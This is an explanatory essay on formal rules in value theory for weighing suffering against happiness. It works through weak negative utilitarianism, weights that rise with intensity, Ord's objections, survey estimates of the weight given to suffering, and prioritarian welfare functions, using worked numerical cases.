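# Formal rules for weighing suffering against happiness: finite weights, priority to the worse off, tranquilism and lexical thresholds

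## What must a rule for weighing suffering against happiness specify?

Many choices leave some people happier and make others suffer more. Value theory, the branch of ethics that asks which states of the world are better than others, studies rules for ranking the possible outcomes. An outcome is a complete description of who exists and how well each of them fares. Philosophers disagree about how much suffering should count in the ranking. It might count the same as happiness, several times as much, or so much that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst of it.

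Arrhenius and Bykvist's study of the ethics of energy use, *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995), starts with the example of a uranium mine. Radiation from the mine gives cancer to a few people who live nearby. A very large number of electricity consumers, who would live well without the mine, live slightly better with it. If there are enough consumers, their small gains add up to more than the suffering of the sick. Is the mine then a change for the better?

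Classical utilitarians add up all happiness and subtract all suffering, no matter whose they are, and judge the outcome with the highest total best. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, defined the greatest happiness as the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with equal amounts of the two cancelling each other. Under this rule, the plain sum, the mine is an improvement.

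Karl Popper objected to this way of counting in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which Toby Ord quotes at length in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Popper wrote that suffering is an appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He also rejected the assumption that degrees of pain are negative degrees of pleasure, which lets a utilitarian add both into one total. And he held that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", especially not one person's pain by another's pleasure.

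A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Someone can feel the appeal for help and still think enough happiness makes up for any pain. Someone else can forbid trades between people but allow them within one life. Popper may not have meant to rank outcomes at all. According to Ord, he later explained that he had offered a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* disputes Ord's account of Popper's views. A critic, R. N. Smart, coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in 1958.

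A person can also put suffering first for purely practical reasons. It may be easier to tell what would hurt people than what would delight them, or relieving misery may take fewer resources than adding joy. A classical utilitarian can accept these reasons and still subtract total suffering from total happiness without giving either extra weight. The rules discussed here rest on the stronger claim that suffering counts for more in itself.

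### Five choices behind the sum

The plain sum hides several decisions that anyone who wants suffering to count for more has to make openly.

A rule must specify what it assigns value to. Welfare might consist in pleasant experience, satisfied preferences, or objective goods such as health and friendship. Arrhenius and Bykvist work with experience because it is simplest. Their smallest unit is a moment of a few seconds at most, and the welfare of a life is the total of its moments. A rule can assign value to the moments, or only to the finished life. In their example, one person has a past worth −9 and a future worth +5, and another has a past worth +7 and a future worth −6.

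Under the plain sum, the choice of carrier makes no difference, since the total is −3 either way. If suffering counts double, the choice matters. When separate periods carry value, the 12 units of happiness and 15 of suffering give a total of 12 − 30 = −18. When whole lives carry value, the first person's life counts as −4 and the second's as +1, so the total is 1 − 8 = −7. The totals differ because, in the second case, happiness within each life offsets 11 of the 15 units of suffering before the rest is doubled.

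Philosophers disagree about whether to attach value to parts of lives or to whole lives. Arrhenius and Bykvist imagine a medicine that ruins a childhood and makes every moment of an already good adulthood just noticeably better. They would refuse it however long the adulthood lasted, so they want value attached to parts of lives. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, a review of Ord's essay, finds it implausible for a rule to override the trades people make within their own lives, but not for it to limit trades between people. His example is a hungry person who decides to stay for the end of a film. The film-goer chooses the discomfort and the child does not, which may partly explain why the two examples strike people differently.

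The rule must also specify the zero level, the point on the welfare scale above which a state or life is good for its subject and below which it is bad. The plain sum doesn't need a zero level to rank outcomes in which the same people exist, because moving the zero shifts every total by the same amount. If suffering counts double, moving the zero can change the ranking, because it changes how much a given loss counts. A fall from 6 to 2 lowers the total by 4 points. Raising the zero by 5 makes the same fall run from +1 to −3, which lowers the total by 1 + (2 × 3) = 7.

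Some measures of welfare have no point that separates happiness from unhappiness. An interval scale, like Celsius temperature, can be used to compare the sizes of two gains, but its zero is arbitrary, so it cannot show whether a person is happy or unhappy. Arrhenius and Bykvist therefore assume a ratio scale, which has a true zero. They compare it to a set of weights in which some weigh nothing and others make any pile lighter. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, works with whole lives and places the zero between lives worth living and lives not worth living. Some scales have no negative values. Contestabile complains that most versions of the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that hospitals use, set death at zero and give even a patient in terrible pain a low positive score.

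A rule must also specify what its units measure. Ord points out that suffering and happiness have no natural common unit, and he can think of only two candidates. The first is how good or bad something is morally, but equal units would then matter equally by definition, which leaves no room for an extra weight. The unit therefore has to be the second, how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's own wellbeing. On that scale, someone who loses 1 unit and gains 1 unit is exactly as well off as before, but whether the exchange is morally neutral remains an open question.

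Comparing units between people is harder. Arrhenius and Bykvist think that it resembles comparing one's present self with a very different future self, and that it need not be exact. Perhaps one person's unit is worth somewhere between half and twice another's. They suggest ranking one outcome at least as high as another only when it does at least as well on every acceptable conversion. Some pairs then go unranked, which seems reasonable when the measurements are this rough.

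A rule must also specify how to combine the welfare of different people. It might add it up, take the average, give priority to the worst off, or count how many people fall below some line. Adding and averaging rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, but they can disagree when its size changes. Averaging does badly in such cases. If everyone in a hell suffers equally, adding more people who suffer just as much doesn't change the average. Arrhenius and Bykvist reject averaging for this reason. Adding is also attractive because it has what Mogensen calls separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on how its outcomes rank. We therefore don't need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were to decide what to do now.

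Finally, a rule must specify how to handle risk, which gets the least attention. Arrhenius and Bykvist assume that each action leads to one known future, and Mogensen mostly sets risk aside. Utilitarians usually rank gambles by expected value: they multiply the total in each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. But a ranking of outcomes known for certain doesn't commit anyone to expected value, so two people who agree on that ranking could still disagree about gambles.

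### Three terms

The compensation rate is the amount of happiness a rule requires to make up for a given amount of suffering. Under the plain sum, 10 units of happiness make up for 10 units of suffering. If suffering counts double, it takes 20 units of happiness.

The amount of happiness needed to outweigh each unit of suffering may be constant, or it may rise as the suffering gets worse. Under some rules, no amount of happiness is enough to outweigh certain suffering.

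A rule has the Archimedean property when enough of any lesser good or harm outweighs any greater one. The plain sum has this property. If a torture counts as 10,000 units of suffering and a headache as 1, then 10,001 headaches are worse than the torture. A rule that caps the total for headaches at 5,000 units lacks the property, because no number of headaches could then outweigh the torture.

Sidgwick saw that adding pleasures together does not quite settle how to weigh suffering against happiness. He insisted that pleasures and pains must stand in definite quantitative relations to each other, but he allowed that the smallest amount of one kind of pleasure might outweigh the greatest amount of another.

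Lexical priority means ranking outcomes by one consideration first and using the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If each outcome is a pair of numbers, with suffering first (as a negative number) and happiness second, then (0, 1) ranks above (−1, 1,000,000) because it contains less suffering. (−1, 5) ranks above (−1, 4) because suffering is equal and the first has more happiness.

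Arrhenius and Bykvist state the general definition for lists of any length: (a₁, …, aₙ) is better than (b₁, …, bₙ) if and only if there is some place i where aᵢ > bᵢ and aⱼ = bⱼ at every earlier place j. Lexical priority always breaks the Archimedean property, since no quantity in a later place can make up for a shortfall in an earlier one. A rule can also break the property without lexical priority, as the rule with a ceiling on headaches does.

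### Four cases

Four cases show how the rules differ. In each, everyone starts at welfare 10, and the same people exist whatever happens. A rule "accepts" a trade if it ranks the outcome with the trade as better. Whether anyone ought to make the trade, or may, is a separate question that depends on one's wider moral theory.

- Case A: a million people lose 0.001 each so that others gain 2,000 units, either all of it going to one person or one unit each to 2,000 people. The losses come to 1,000, so the plain sum favours accepting, at +1,000, in both versions.
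- Case B: one person loses 10,000, through torture, and a million people gain 1 each. The plain sum again favours accepting, at +990,000.
- Case C: either one person loses 10,000 or a hundred million people each lose 1, through a headache. The headaches cost 100,000,000 in total, so on the plain sum they are worse than the torture, ten thousand times over.
- Case D: someone faces a one-in-a-billion chance of the torture in return for a certain gain of 1. The expected loss is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00001. The plain sum, with expected value for the risk, favours accepting, at +0.99999.

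These cases differ in whether anyone's life falls below zero, the level at which a life becomes bad. The losers in Case A end at 9.999, so none of their lives becomes bad, while the victim in Case B ends at −9,990. In Case C, the people with headaches end at 9. Whether they count as suffering depends on the carrier, meaning whether the rule looks at stretches of time or whole lives, because a headache is a bad stretch of time within a good life.

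The figure of 10,000 fixes a ratio between the torture and a headache, and a reader may find it far too low. Suppose the torture counts as a loss of a billion units instead. The plain sum then favours rejecting Case B as it stands, but accepting it once the winners number more than a billion. A bigger number moves the point at which the trade becomes acceptable but cannot remove it, because the plain sum has the Archimedean property. Uncertainty about how to compare different people's welfare has a similar effect. With the original figures, the verdict in Case B holds until one unit of the victim's welfare is worth a hundred units of everyone else's.

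Arrhenius and Bykvist accept strange test cases that are merely beyond present technology, such as those with enormous populations, but give little weight to cases that would require a change in human nature. By that standard, the most doubtful part of these examples is the single winner in Case A, who ends at 2,010 when everyone else is near 10. The version with 2,000 winners doesn't have this problem.

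### Names for the rules

The two main ways of classifying views that give suffering extra importance use the word "weak" differently. Ord sorts them by how heavily suffering counts, into absolute, lexical, lexical threshold and weak views. Knutsson (2016) considers Ord's essay an inadequate guide to the subject because it makes strong claims without enough caveats, but its labels have proved useful, and Mogensen borrows one of them. Arrhenius and Bykvist call a view "strong" if happiness does not count at all, and "weak" if happiness counts for something but less than suffering. Under their definitions a lexical view is weak, since happiness can break ties. The EA Forum wiki entry *Negative utilitarianism* classifies the same view as "strong". From here on, weak negative utilitarianism means only the rule that sums happiness and suffering after multiplying suffering by a finite number above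 one.

Arrhenius and Bykvist class their own theory as a weighted view, but it fits Ord's definition of a lexical threshold view. It puts a ceiling on the total value of happiness and no limit on the badness of suffering, so once the suffering in an outcome is bad enough to pass that ceiling, no amount of happiness can make up for it.

Two of the rules discussed below originated outside this family. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of fixed size matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not that person is suffering. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism changes the account of welfare rather than the weights. It holds that an experience is bad to the extent that it contains a craving for change, and that an experience without such a craving cannot be improved.

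| Rule | How happiness counts | Ord's label | Arrhenius and Bykvist's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Equally with suffering | Classical utilitarianism | Total utilitarianism |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | At a fixed fraction of suffering | Weak | Weak, equal-weighted |
| Prioritarianism | More for those who are worse off | None | None; nearest to weak, unequal-weighted |
| Tranquilism | Only as the absence of craving | None | None |
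| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Not at all | Absolute | Strong |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | Only to break ties | Lexical | Weak, lexical |
| Lexical threshold views | Fully or partly, until suffering passes a threshold | Lexical threshold | No separate label; their own theory fits the description |

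## What does it mean to give suffering a larger but finite weight?

Weak negative utilitarianism, the simplest rule that gives suffering extra weight, ranks outcomes by the formula

V = H − kS

where H is the total happiness in an outcome, S is the total suffering (written as a positive number) and k is a constant above 1. The compensation rate is always k, whether the suffering comes from a headache or from torture. When k equals 1, the formula is the plain sum. Knutsson applies the label to any larger value, from views that care almost as much about happiness as about suffering to views that care about almost nothing but suffering. Some writers reserve similar names for a vastly greater weight.

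In Case B, one person loses 10,000 units through torture and a million people gain 1 each. With k = 3, V changes by 1,000,000 − (3 × 10,000) = +970,000, so the trade is still acceptable under this rule. (If whole lives carry value, the change is +970,020, because the victim's first 10 lost units are lost happiness and aren't multiplied by k.) The trade becomes unacceptable once k passes 100. But like the plain sum, the rule has the Archimedean property, so whatever the value of k, the trade is acceptable if more than 10,000 × k people gain.

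Raising k to 101 would block Case B, but a headache of 1 unit would then need 101 units of happiness to make up for it. Everyone in the four cases starts at welfare 10, so one headache would outweigh the entire welfare of ten people. Because the same k applies to both torture and headaches, a value large enough for torture looks absurd for headaches.

### Weights that rise with intensity

A rule can avoid this by letting the weight grow with the intensity of suffering. Knutsson draws such a view as a curve on which each further unit of a person's suffering is worse than the one before. For example, suppose that an experience of suffering at intensity s has a badness of s to the power 1.5, and that happiness gets no extra weight.

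| Intensity of suffering | Badness | Happiness needed per unit of suffering | Happiness needed for the last unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | about 150 |

The compensation rate now depends on how bad things already are. One unit of happiness offsets a headache, as under the plain sum, but offsetting torture at intensity 10,000 takes a million. Case B becomes an exact tie, and one more winner would make it acceptable. The last column matters for partial relief. Easing the torture by one unit is worth about 150 units of happiness, more than the average of 100, because relief removes the worst units first.

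With a fixed k, we need only the torture's total of 10,000, but with a rising weight we also have to know how that total divides into intensity and duration. If the torture consists of a hundred moments at intensity 100, its badness is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, so Case B comes out at +900,000 and is acceptable under this rule. The extra weight depends on how bad an experience is, whereas under prioritarianism it depends on how well off the person is.

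Knutsson also draws a version in which the value of a person's happiness at any moment levels off below a ceiling. That makes it harder for one ecstatic person to compensate for torture. Enough happy people could still do so, unless the combined value of their happiness also has a ceiling.

### What k measures

The calculations so far depend on a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness being the same size before anyone applies k. Ord thinks that only a person's own wellbeing can supply this common unit. Suppose a woman would accept one minute of a certain pain only in exchange for at least five minutes of a certain pleasure. If her trades fix the units, each minute of the pain counts as 5 and each minute of the pleasure as 1. These values already reflect her reluctance, so k acts as a second discount. With k = 3, it would take fifteen minutes of the pleasure to outweigh a minute of pain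 that she would accept in exchange for five.

In his critique for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding argues that Ord overlooks felt intensity. If a minute of the pain feels as strong as a minute of the pleasure, each counts as 1 unit, and k = 5 describes the woman's own preference. It is coherent to say that suffering at some intensity is worse than happiness at the same intensity is good. The Center's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* likewise argues that even if the best pleasure and the worst suffering were equally intense, they would not necessarily be equally important.

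Giving suffering a larger but finite weight requires a way to match a pain with a pleasure. One suggestion is to count just noticeable differences, so that a pain and a pleasure match if the same number of barely detectable steps separates each from a neutral state. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed it. But the count may only measure how finely a person can tell states apart. A wine taster, for example, might distinguish dozens of slightly different pleasures that matter very little to her.

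Jamie Mayerfeld, who defended an asymmetry in his book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*, thinks we can judge intuitively which suffering is about as great as a given happiness. Reducing Suffering's *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?* mentions asking people to rate how intense an experience seems, or examining brain activity. But a reply to Ord on the site Socrethics points out, drawing on psychometrics, that positive and negative feelings carry different information and psychologists have to measure them separately. Rating a pain and a pleasure both 7 therefore doesn't show that they are equally strong.

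James Griffin raised a more basic doubt in his 1979 article "Is Unhappiness Morally More Important Than Happiness?" He set utilitarianism aside and asked whether promoting happiness is a "slighter obligation" than eliminating unhappiness. People who also believe in rights or equality could accept that claim, which he called the Weak Negative Doctrine. According to Knutsson, Griffin suspected that judging a pleasure and a pain to be equal in amount is often the same as being indifferent to having both. If so, nobody can first find the amounts equal and then discover that the pain matters more. Griffin concluded that he knew of no plausible form of the doctrine.

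Thomas Hurka returned to the problem in "Asymmetries in Value" (2010), where he groups Mayerfeld with G. E. Moore, who held that pain is a great evil and pleasure has at most slight value. Both assume we can compare the intensities of pains and pleasures without first deciding how much they matter. An objector could reply that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure just means the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. If so, Hurka writes, the difference between symmetric and asymmetric views disappears.

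Knutsson largely accepts this objection, but he points out that it affects the plain sum just as much, because nobody can give equal weight to equal amounts without a way to tell whether the amounts are equal. He imagines a classical utilitarian who judges the misery of a person about to commit suicide to be equal in amount to the joy of a researcher who makes the discovery of a lifetime. Someone with a more negative view replies that the joy is much smaller, and that only a heroin rush, or some happiness no human has ever felt, would equal the misery. Both may give happiness and suffering equal weight and still disagree about how much of each there is.

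Someone who scores the torture at 10,000 and weights suffering by k = 3 ranks every outcome the same way as a classical utilitarian who scores the torture at 30,000 and triples the scores for all other suffering. Nobody could tell from their rankings which of them holds the asymmetric view. So k has a separate meaning only if something other than the ranking fixes the units, such as people's own wellbeing or the felt strength of their experiences.

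### A trade that everyone wants

Ord's main argument against giving suffering extra weight is that it can rank an outcome as worse even when it is better for everyone. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, which leaves each person 5 units of wellbeing better off. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), V changes by 10 − 15 = −5 for each person. Ord adds that a negative utilitarian would be obliged to prevent the trade, and to stop friends and family from making similar sensible trades, which he finds absurd.

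The problem remains with a smaller k. If k = 1.5, a person who accepts 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness gains 1, but V falls by 1.5. For any k above 1, the rule rejects trades that return more than one but fewer than k units of happiness per unit of suffering, even though these trades benefit the people who make them.

Tännsjö has used a similar case against versions of prioritarianism that give suffering more weight. If doctors save a certain patient, the rest of her life will contain 100 more units of happiness than of suffering, yet the weighted total will be −1. This would happen, for example, with 201 units of happiness, 101 of suffering and a weight of 2. On such a theory, the doctors should let her die, although her life would be well worth living from her own point of view.

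Knutsson (2016) first responds to Ord's everyday examples of people who go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. He says a healthy person who does these things may never fall below zero, and even if she does, exercise prevents worse suffering later. In his cleaner case, a person lets a medical company make her ill for a while and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks a rule under which this is a mistake is reasonable. It probably is, but perhaps because the deal is bad for her. Ord's argument concerns deals that are good for the people who accept them, and the champagne case doesn't show that a rule may count those as mistakes.

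A better reply gives suffering its extra weight when we assess how well a life goes for the person living it. Knutsson distinguishes this step from the later one of assessing how good an outcome is, based on how well people's lives go. If we measure by felt intensity, and suffering is three times as bad for a person as equally intense happiness is good for her, then taking 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness leaves her 5 units worse off, so the trade is not in her interest. Vinding gives the same answer, and Stuart Rachels has defended a view of this sort, on which a person is better off with a neutral experience than with suffering and ecstasy for equal lengths of time.

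This answers Ord, but it also changes the theory. The ranking of outcomes becomes a plain sum of wellbeing, and the asymmetry becomes a claim about what is good for a person. One awkward consequence is that a woman who takes the trade gladly, and never regrets it, has still made her life worse. Vinding points out that people often choose badly for themselves, as smokers do. But if people's considered choices are any evidence of what is good for them, the right weight will differ between people, because one person accepts a unit of suffering for two of happiness and another refuses it even for ten.

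Knutsson mentions another way out, which is to deny that anything is good or bad *for* individuals. No trade could then be good for everyone. Anyone who accepts this can no longer get units from wellbeing and has to rely on felt intensity.

Vinding also reverses the case. Suppose everyone refuses to undergo 5 units of intense suffering in return for 10 units of intense pleasure. A classical utilitarian would have them accept, and so would override their wishes too. This is a fair objection to someone who measures by felt intensity. It doesn't apply to Ord, who measures in units of wellbeing, because a deal that really was against everyone's interests could not give them 10 of those units for the loss of 5.

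He adds that the moments of suffering in Ord's trade remain bad for whoever is in them, and that it isn't obvious how happiness at other moments makes up for this. If he is right, no compensation rate is high enough, so a defender of a finite k cannot use this argument. Vinding responds to the supposed duty to prevent trades by saying that policing other people's choices would do far more harm than good. This removes the duty but doesn't change how the view ranks the outcomes.

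Another option is to apply the weight to whole lives, so that k multiplies only the welfare of lives that are bad overall. If a person with a lifetime welfare of 10 accepts 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness, their welfare rises to 15 and V rises by 5. Under this rule, V always goes up when someone's lifetime welfare goes up, so an outcome that is better for everyone can never rank lower. But suffering, however intense, gets no extra weight in a life that stays good overall.

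### What people answer when asked

Even if the units were settled, someone would have to choose the weight. Psychologists have tried to infer it from people's judgments. In a 2001 pilot study, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and either give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure or give ten other people one minute each. Everyone refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody named fewer than 800. When asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said that no number would be enough. However, the participants were saying what they would do themselves, and someone can refuse to cause pain while thinking that the outcome would be better.

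In three online experiments with Americans, reported in *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked what percentage of a world's people would have to be happy, with the rest unhappy, for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative". Some participants instead judged a world in which everyone has the same mix of happy and unhappy time. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, each answer can be converted into k. Someone who requires 75% happiness accepts 25 units of suffering for 75 units of happiness, so k is 3.

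The first experiment (474 participants after exclusions) compared happiness such as falling in love with unhappiness such as being tortured. The second (356 participants) used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss, with −1 and +1 as very mild states. Each participant saw one of the four combinations of mild or extreme happiness with mild or extreme unhappiness. In the third (278 participants), both states were mild and were described in the instructions as exactly equally intense.

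| What participants judged | Average happiness required | Ratio of happiness to suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Love against torture, across people | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Love against torture, within lives | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| Extreme happiness against extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness against extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness against mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness against mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
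| Equal intensity stated, across people | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| Equal intensity stated, within lives | 60.4% | 1.5 |

The ratio of 3 in the first experiment probably reflects more than k. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, as Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, and a classical utilitarian who thought so would also require a majority to be happy.

The second experiment offers weak support for a weight that rises with intensity. Participants required more happiness when both states were extreme (72.0%) than when both were mild (64.6%), but the difference was significant in a simple test and not in one that corrected for multiple comparisons (p = .06).

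A bigger problem with reading these answers as weights is that no single k fits them. Take extreme happiness at +100 and mild suffering at −1. Under the plain sum, a world with 1 happy person in every 100 is already positive, since 100 − 99 = +1. With k = 3, 3 in 100 would be enough, but participants wanted 62. With mild happiness and extreme suffering, the plain sum requires more than 99 happy people in every 100, but participants accepted 82. On the scale's own numbers, they gave suffering far too much weight in the first condition and far too little in the second. If they took "mild" to mean 10 instead of 1, the plain sum would require about 9% and 91%, and the mismatch would remain. Participants seem to have partly counted how many people were happy or unhappy, and paid limited attention to how happy or unhappy each person was.

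The third experiment is the most relevant to Ord's argument. Participants read that anyone in this world who had an hour of the good experience and an hour of the bad one would consider the whole thing neutral. These units are close to Ord's because they are based on people's own evaluations. Participants still wanted about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering, even within a single life. On average, then, they applied the second discount, and they judged some lives bad on balance that the people living them would call good. Caviola and colleagues note that this is not contradictory, though Ord would presumably say that the participants were wrong.

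Many participants didn't apply any discount. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which is what the plain sum implies. This split doesn't show in the average, and converting the average into a k is even more misleading. If half of a group answers 51% and the other half 90%, the average of 70.5% gives a k of about 2.4, although half the group has a k of about 1 and the other half a k of 9.

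Caviola and colleagues also found a contrary result. They asked 157 people how much better or worse a world of a million neutral people would become with one extra person at either +100 or −100. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, the average rating was 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for adding the unhappy person. The distances of these two ratings from the midpoint did not differ significantly.

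Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, written for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, calls these findings seemingly contradictory. He suspects that the wording of the question is responsible. Participants in the three earlier experiments were asked when a world becomes positive, but not when it becomes negative. A person might call a world positive once 62% of its people are happy, negative once 62% are unhappy, and neither in between. She would weigh happiness and suffering equally, but her answer in the experiments would look as if she gave suffering extra weight. An inexpensive follow-up that asked participants both questions would settle this.

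An anonymous second reviewer doubted that participants' answers express moral views at all. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) objects that the utilitarian framework leaves out important parts of human flourishing. In a summary of both reviews, David Reinstein quotes the same reviewer as saying that participants had trouble with totals. In a later experiment in the series, only 35% worked out total welfare correctly for happy people, and 26% for unhappy people. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none. One of the researchers, commenting on *The psychology of population ethics*, called most people's reactions to such questions very uninformed and often inconsistent.

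Such data can show that many people give suffering a moderate extra weight and that many others weigh suffering and happiness equally, but not which view is correct. A k measured in one set of units also doesn't carry over to another. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the survey asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the total for humanity becomes negative. But those evaluations place lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Researchers have to decide which rung represents zero wellbeing, and nobody has shown that a step below that rung is as large as a step above it.

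Better surveys might move the figure up or down, but a k anywhere near these averages would still favor the trade in Case B. The trade needs more than 15,000 winners if k = 1.5 and more than 30,000 if k = 3, and the case has a million. Some participants in Rozin and Royzman's pilot said that no number of people would be enough. Only their answer rules out such trades altogether, and no finite k can express it.

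## Does priority to the worse off give suffering the right weight?

Prioritarianism gives the extra weight to badly off people rather than to suffering as such. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view and gave its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are."

Parfit started from a case of Thomas Nagel's. A parent with one healthy child and one seriously ill child must choose between a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, and a city, where the ill child would get treatment. Parfit set the healthy child's well-being at 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the ill child's at 9 and 10 respectively. The plain sum favours the suburb, 34 to 30. Nagel thought that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision, but Parfit pointed out that the parent might not care about equality. People high on a mountain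 find it hard to breathe, and they would even if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, helping the ill child may matter more because the child is badly off, regardless of how well off anyone else is.

An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that things get better in one respect if the healthy child falls ill too. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. The priority view avoids it because, on that view, a loss that benefits nobody is not an improvement in any respect.

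The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formal version. It ranks outcomes by

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where each w is one person's lifetime welfare and g is a function that always rises with w, but ever more slowly. If g is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to V, and it takes a rise from 4 to 9 to add another 1. In Nagel's case the square root still favours the suburb, 8 to 7.63. A more sharply curved function, g(w) = −1/w, narrowly favours the city, −0.150 to −0.151. So the priority view doesn't settle the case until someone chooses g. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, count this flexibility as an advantage, since the choice of g can give the worse off anything from almost no priority to almost absolute priority.

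The formula follows from a few simple conditions. Suppose that a ranking depends only on people's welfare, not on who has it, and that it counts a gain for one person as an improvement if nobody else loses. Suppose also that unaffected people have no influence on the ranking (separability) and that very small changes in welfare never overturn a strict ranking. The plain sum of welfare meets all these conditions. Prioritarians add the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them shrinks, makes the outcome better. Any ranking that meets all of these conditions must order outcomes by the sum of g(w) for some g of this shape.

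John Broome has questioned whether this is a new theory. If we call g(w) a person's "welfare", prioritarianism becomes the plain sum. As with the constant k, the theory has content only if we can measure welfare without looking at the ranking first. Some prioritarians measure it by the gambles a person would accept (von Neumann-Morgenstern utility). Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that the intuition in favour of helping the worse off does not support a theory built on that measure. A prioritarian therefore seems to need some independent sense of how large a benefit is.

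### Badly off people and bad experiences

Prioritarianism can give severe pain very little weight when it occurs in a good life. Suppose 19 units of pain from a kidney stone lower the value of an excellent life from 100 to 81. With the square root as g, this lowers V by 1. Someone else, whose life would have been worth 4, misses out on 3 units of happiness and ends at 1. This also lowers V by 1, so the 19 units of pain count no more than the 3 units of missed happiness. Under weak negative utilitarianism, with k = 3 and value attached to periods of time, the pain would count for 57 and the missed happiness for 3.

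The weight also rises smoothly as welfare falls, with no jump at zero. A step from −1 to 0 therefore matters only a little more than a step from 0 to 1, and a person at 50 has priority over a person at 60 although neither is suffering. People who care about suffering often care about the badly off too, but a fortunate person in agony is suffering without being badly off overall.

A prioritarian can bring them closer together by applying g to moments instead of whole lives. An hour of agony then gets a large weight however good the rest of the life is. But this version brings back Ord's problem, where the rule rejects a trade that everyone wants. Suppose a life has two equal periods, with welfare of either 4 and 4 or 0 and 9. The uneven life contains more welfare, 9 against 8, but applying the square root to each period gives it a score of 0 + 3 = 3, against 2 + 2 = 4 for the even life. If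 everyone faced this choice, the rule would rank the outcome that is better for everyone below the other. Applying the weight to whole lives avoids this, as it does with a finite k.

Someone who applies g to moments could deny that the value of a life is the sum of its periods, and say that the even life is better for the person who lives it. The same reply defended a finite k, and it has the same drawback here. The sections below apply g to whole lives, as the standard version does.

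### Welfare below zero

The examples so far contain only positive numbers, and this is no accident. Economists usually choose g from a family of power functions, which Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, write as

g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

with the logarithm of w when γ = 1. A larger γ (gamma) gives more priority to the worse off. Setting γ to ½ gives the square root, apart from a factor of 2, and setting it to 2 gives −1/w.

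These functions fail for lives that are bad overall. The square root and logarithm of −5 are not real numbers. The function −1/w scores a bad life at −5 as +0.2 and a good life at +5 as −0.2, so it ranks the bad life higher. The cube root is defined for negative numbers and rises throughout, but below zero it gives further suffering less weight the worse off someone already is. A fall from −1 to −8 lowers the score by 1, and so does a fall from −8 to −27, although the second fall is almost three times as large.

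One repair is to move the zero below the worst life anyone could have, so that every number is positive. Adler and Treich show that the location of the zero matters a great deal, because with a power function the weight on an extra unit of welfare is w^(−γ), which grows towards infinity as w approaches zero. They call the zero "a kind of point of absolute priority" and treat its location as a moral choice.

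In Case B, one person's torture brings a million people 1 unit each, and the rule's verdict depends on where the zero is. With g(w) = −1/w and the zero at −10,000, the victim falls from 10,010 to 10, measured from that zero. This lowers the weighted total by about 0.1, while the others' gains raise it by about 0.01, so the rule rejects the trade. Moving the zero to −100,000 changes nobody's welfare, but it makes the gains about ninety times as large as the loss, so the rule accepts the trade.

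The exponential form, also called the Kolm-Pollak form, avoids this:

g(w) = 1 − exp(−aw)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and a is a positive number that sets the strength of the priority. The function is defined at every level of welfare and always rises, but each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before. Moving the zero point of welfare doesn't change how the function ranks outcomes with the same people, because adding a constant c to everyone's welfare multiplies every gain and loss in V by the same factor, exp(−ac). Lumer argues in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions* that exponential functions fit prioritarian intuitions best.

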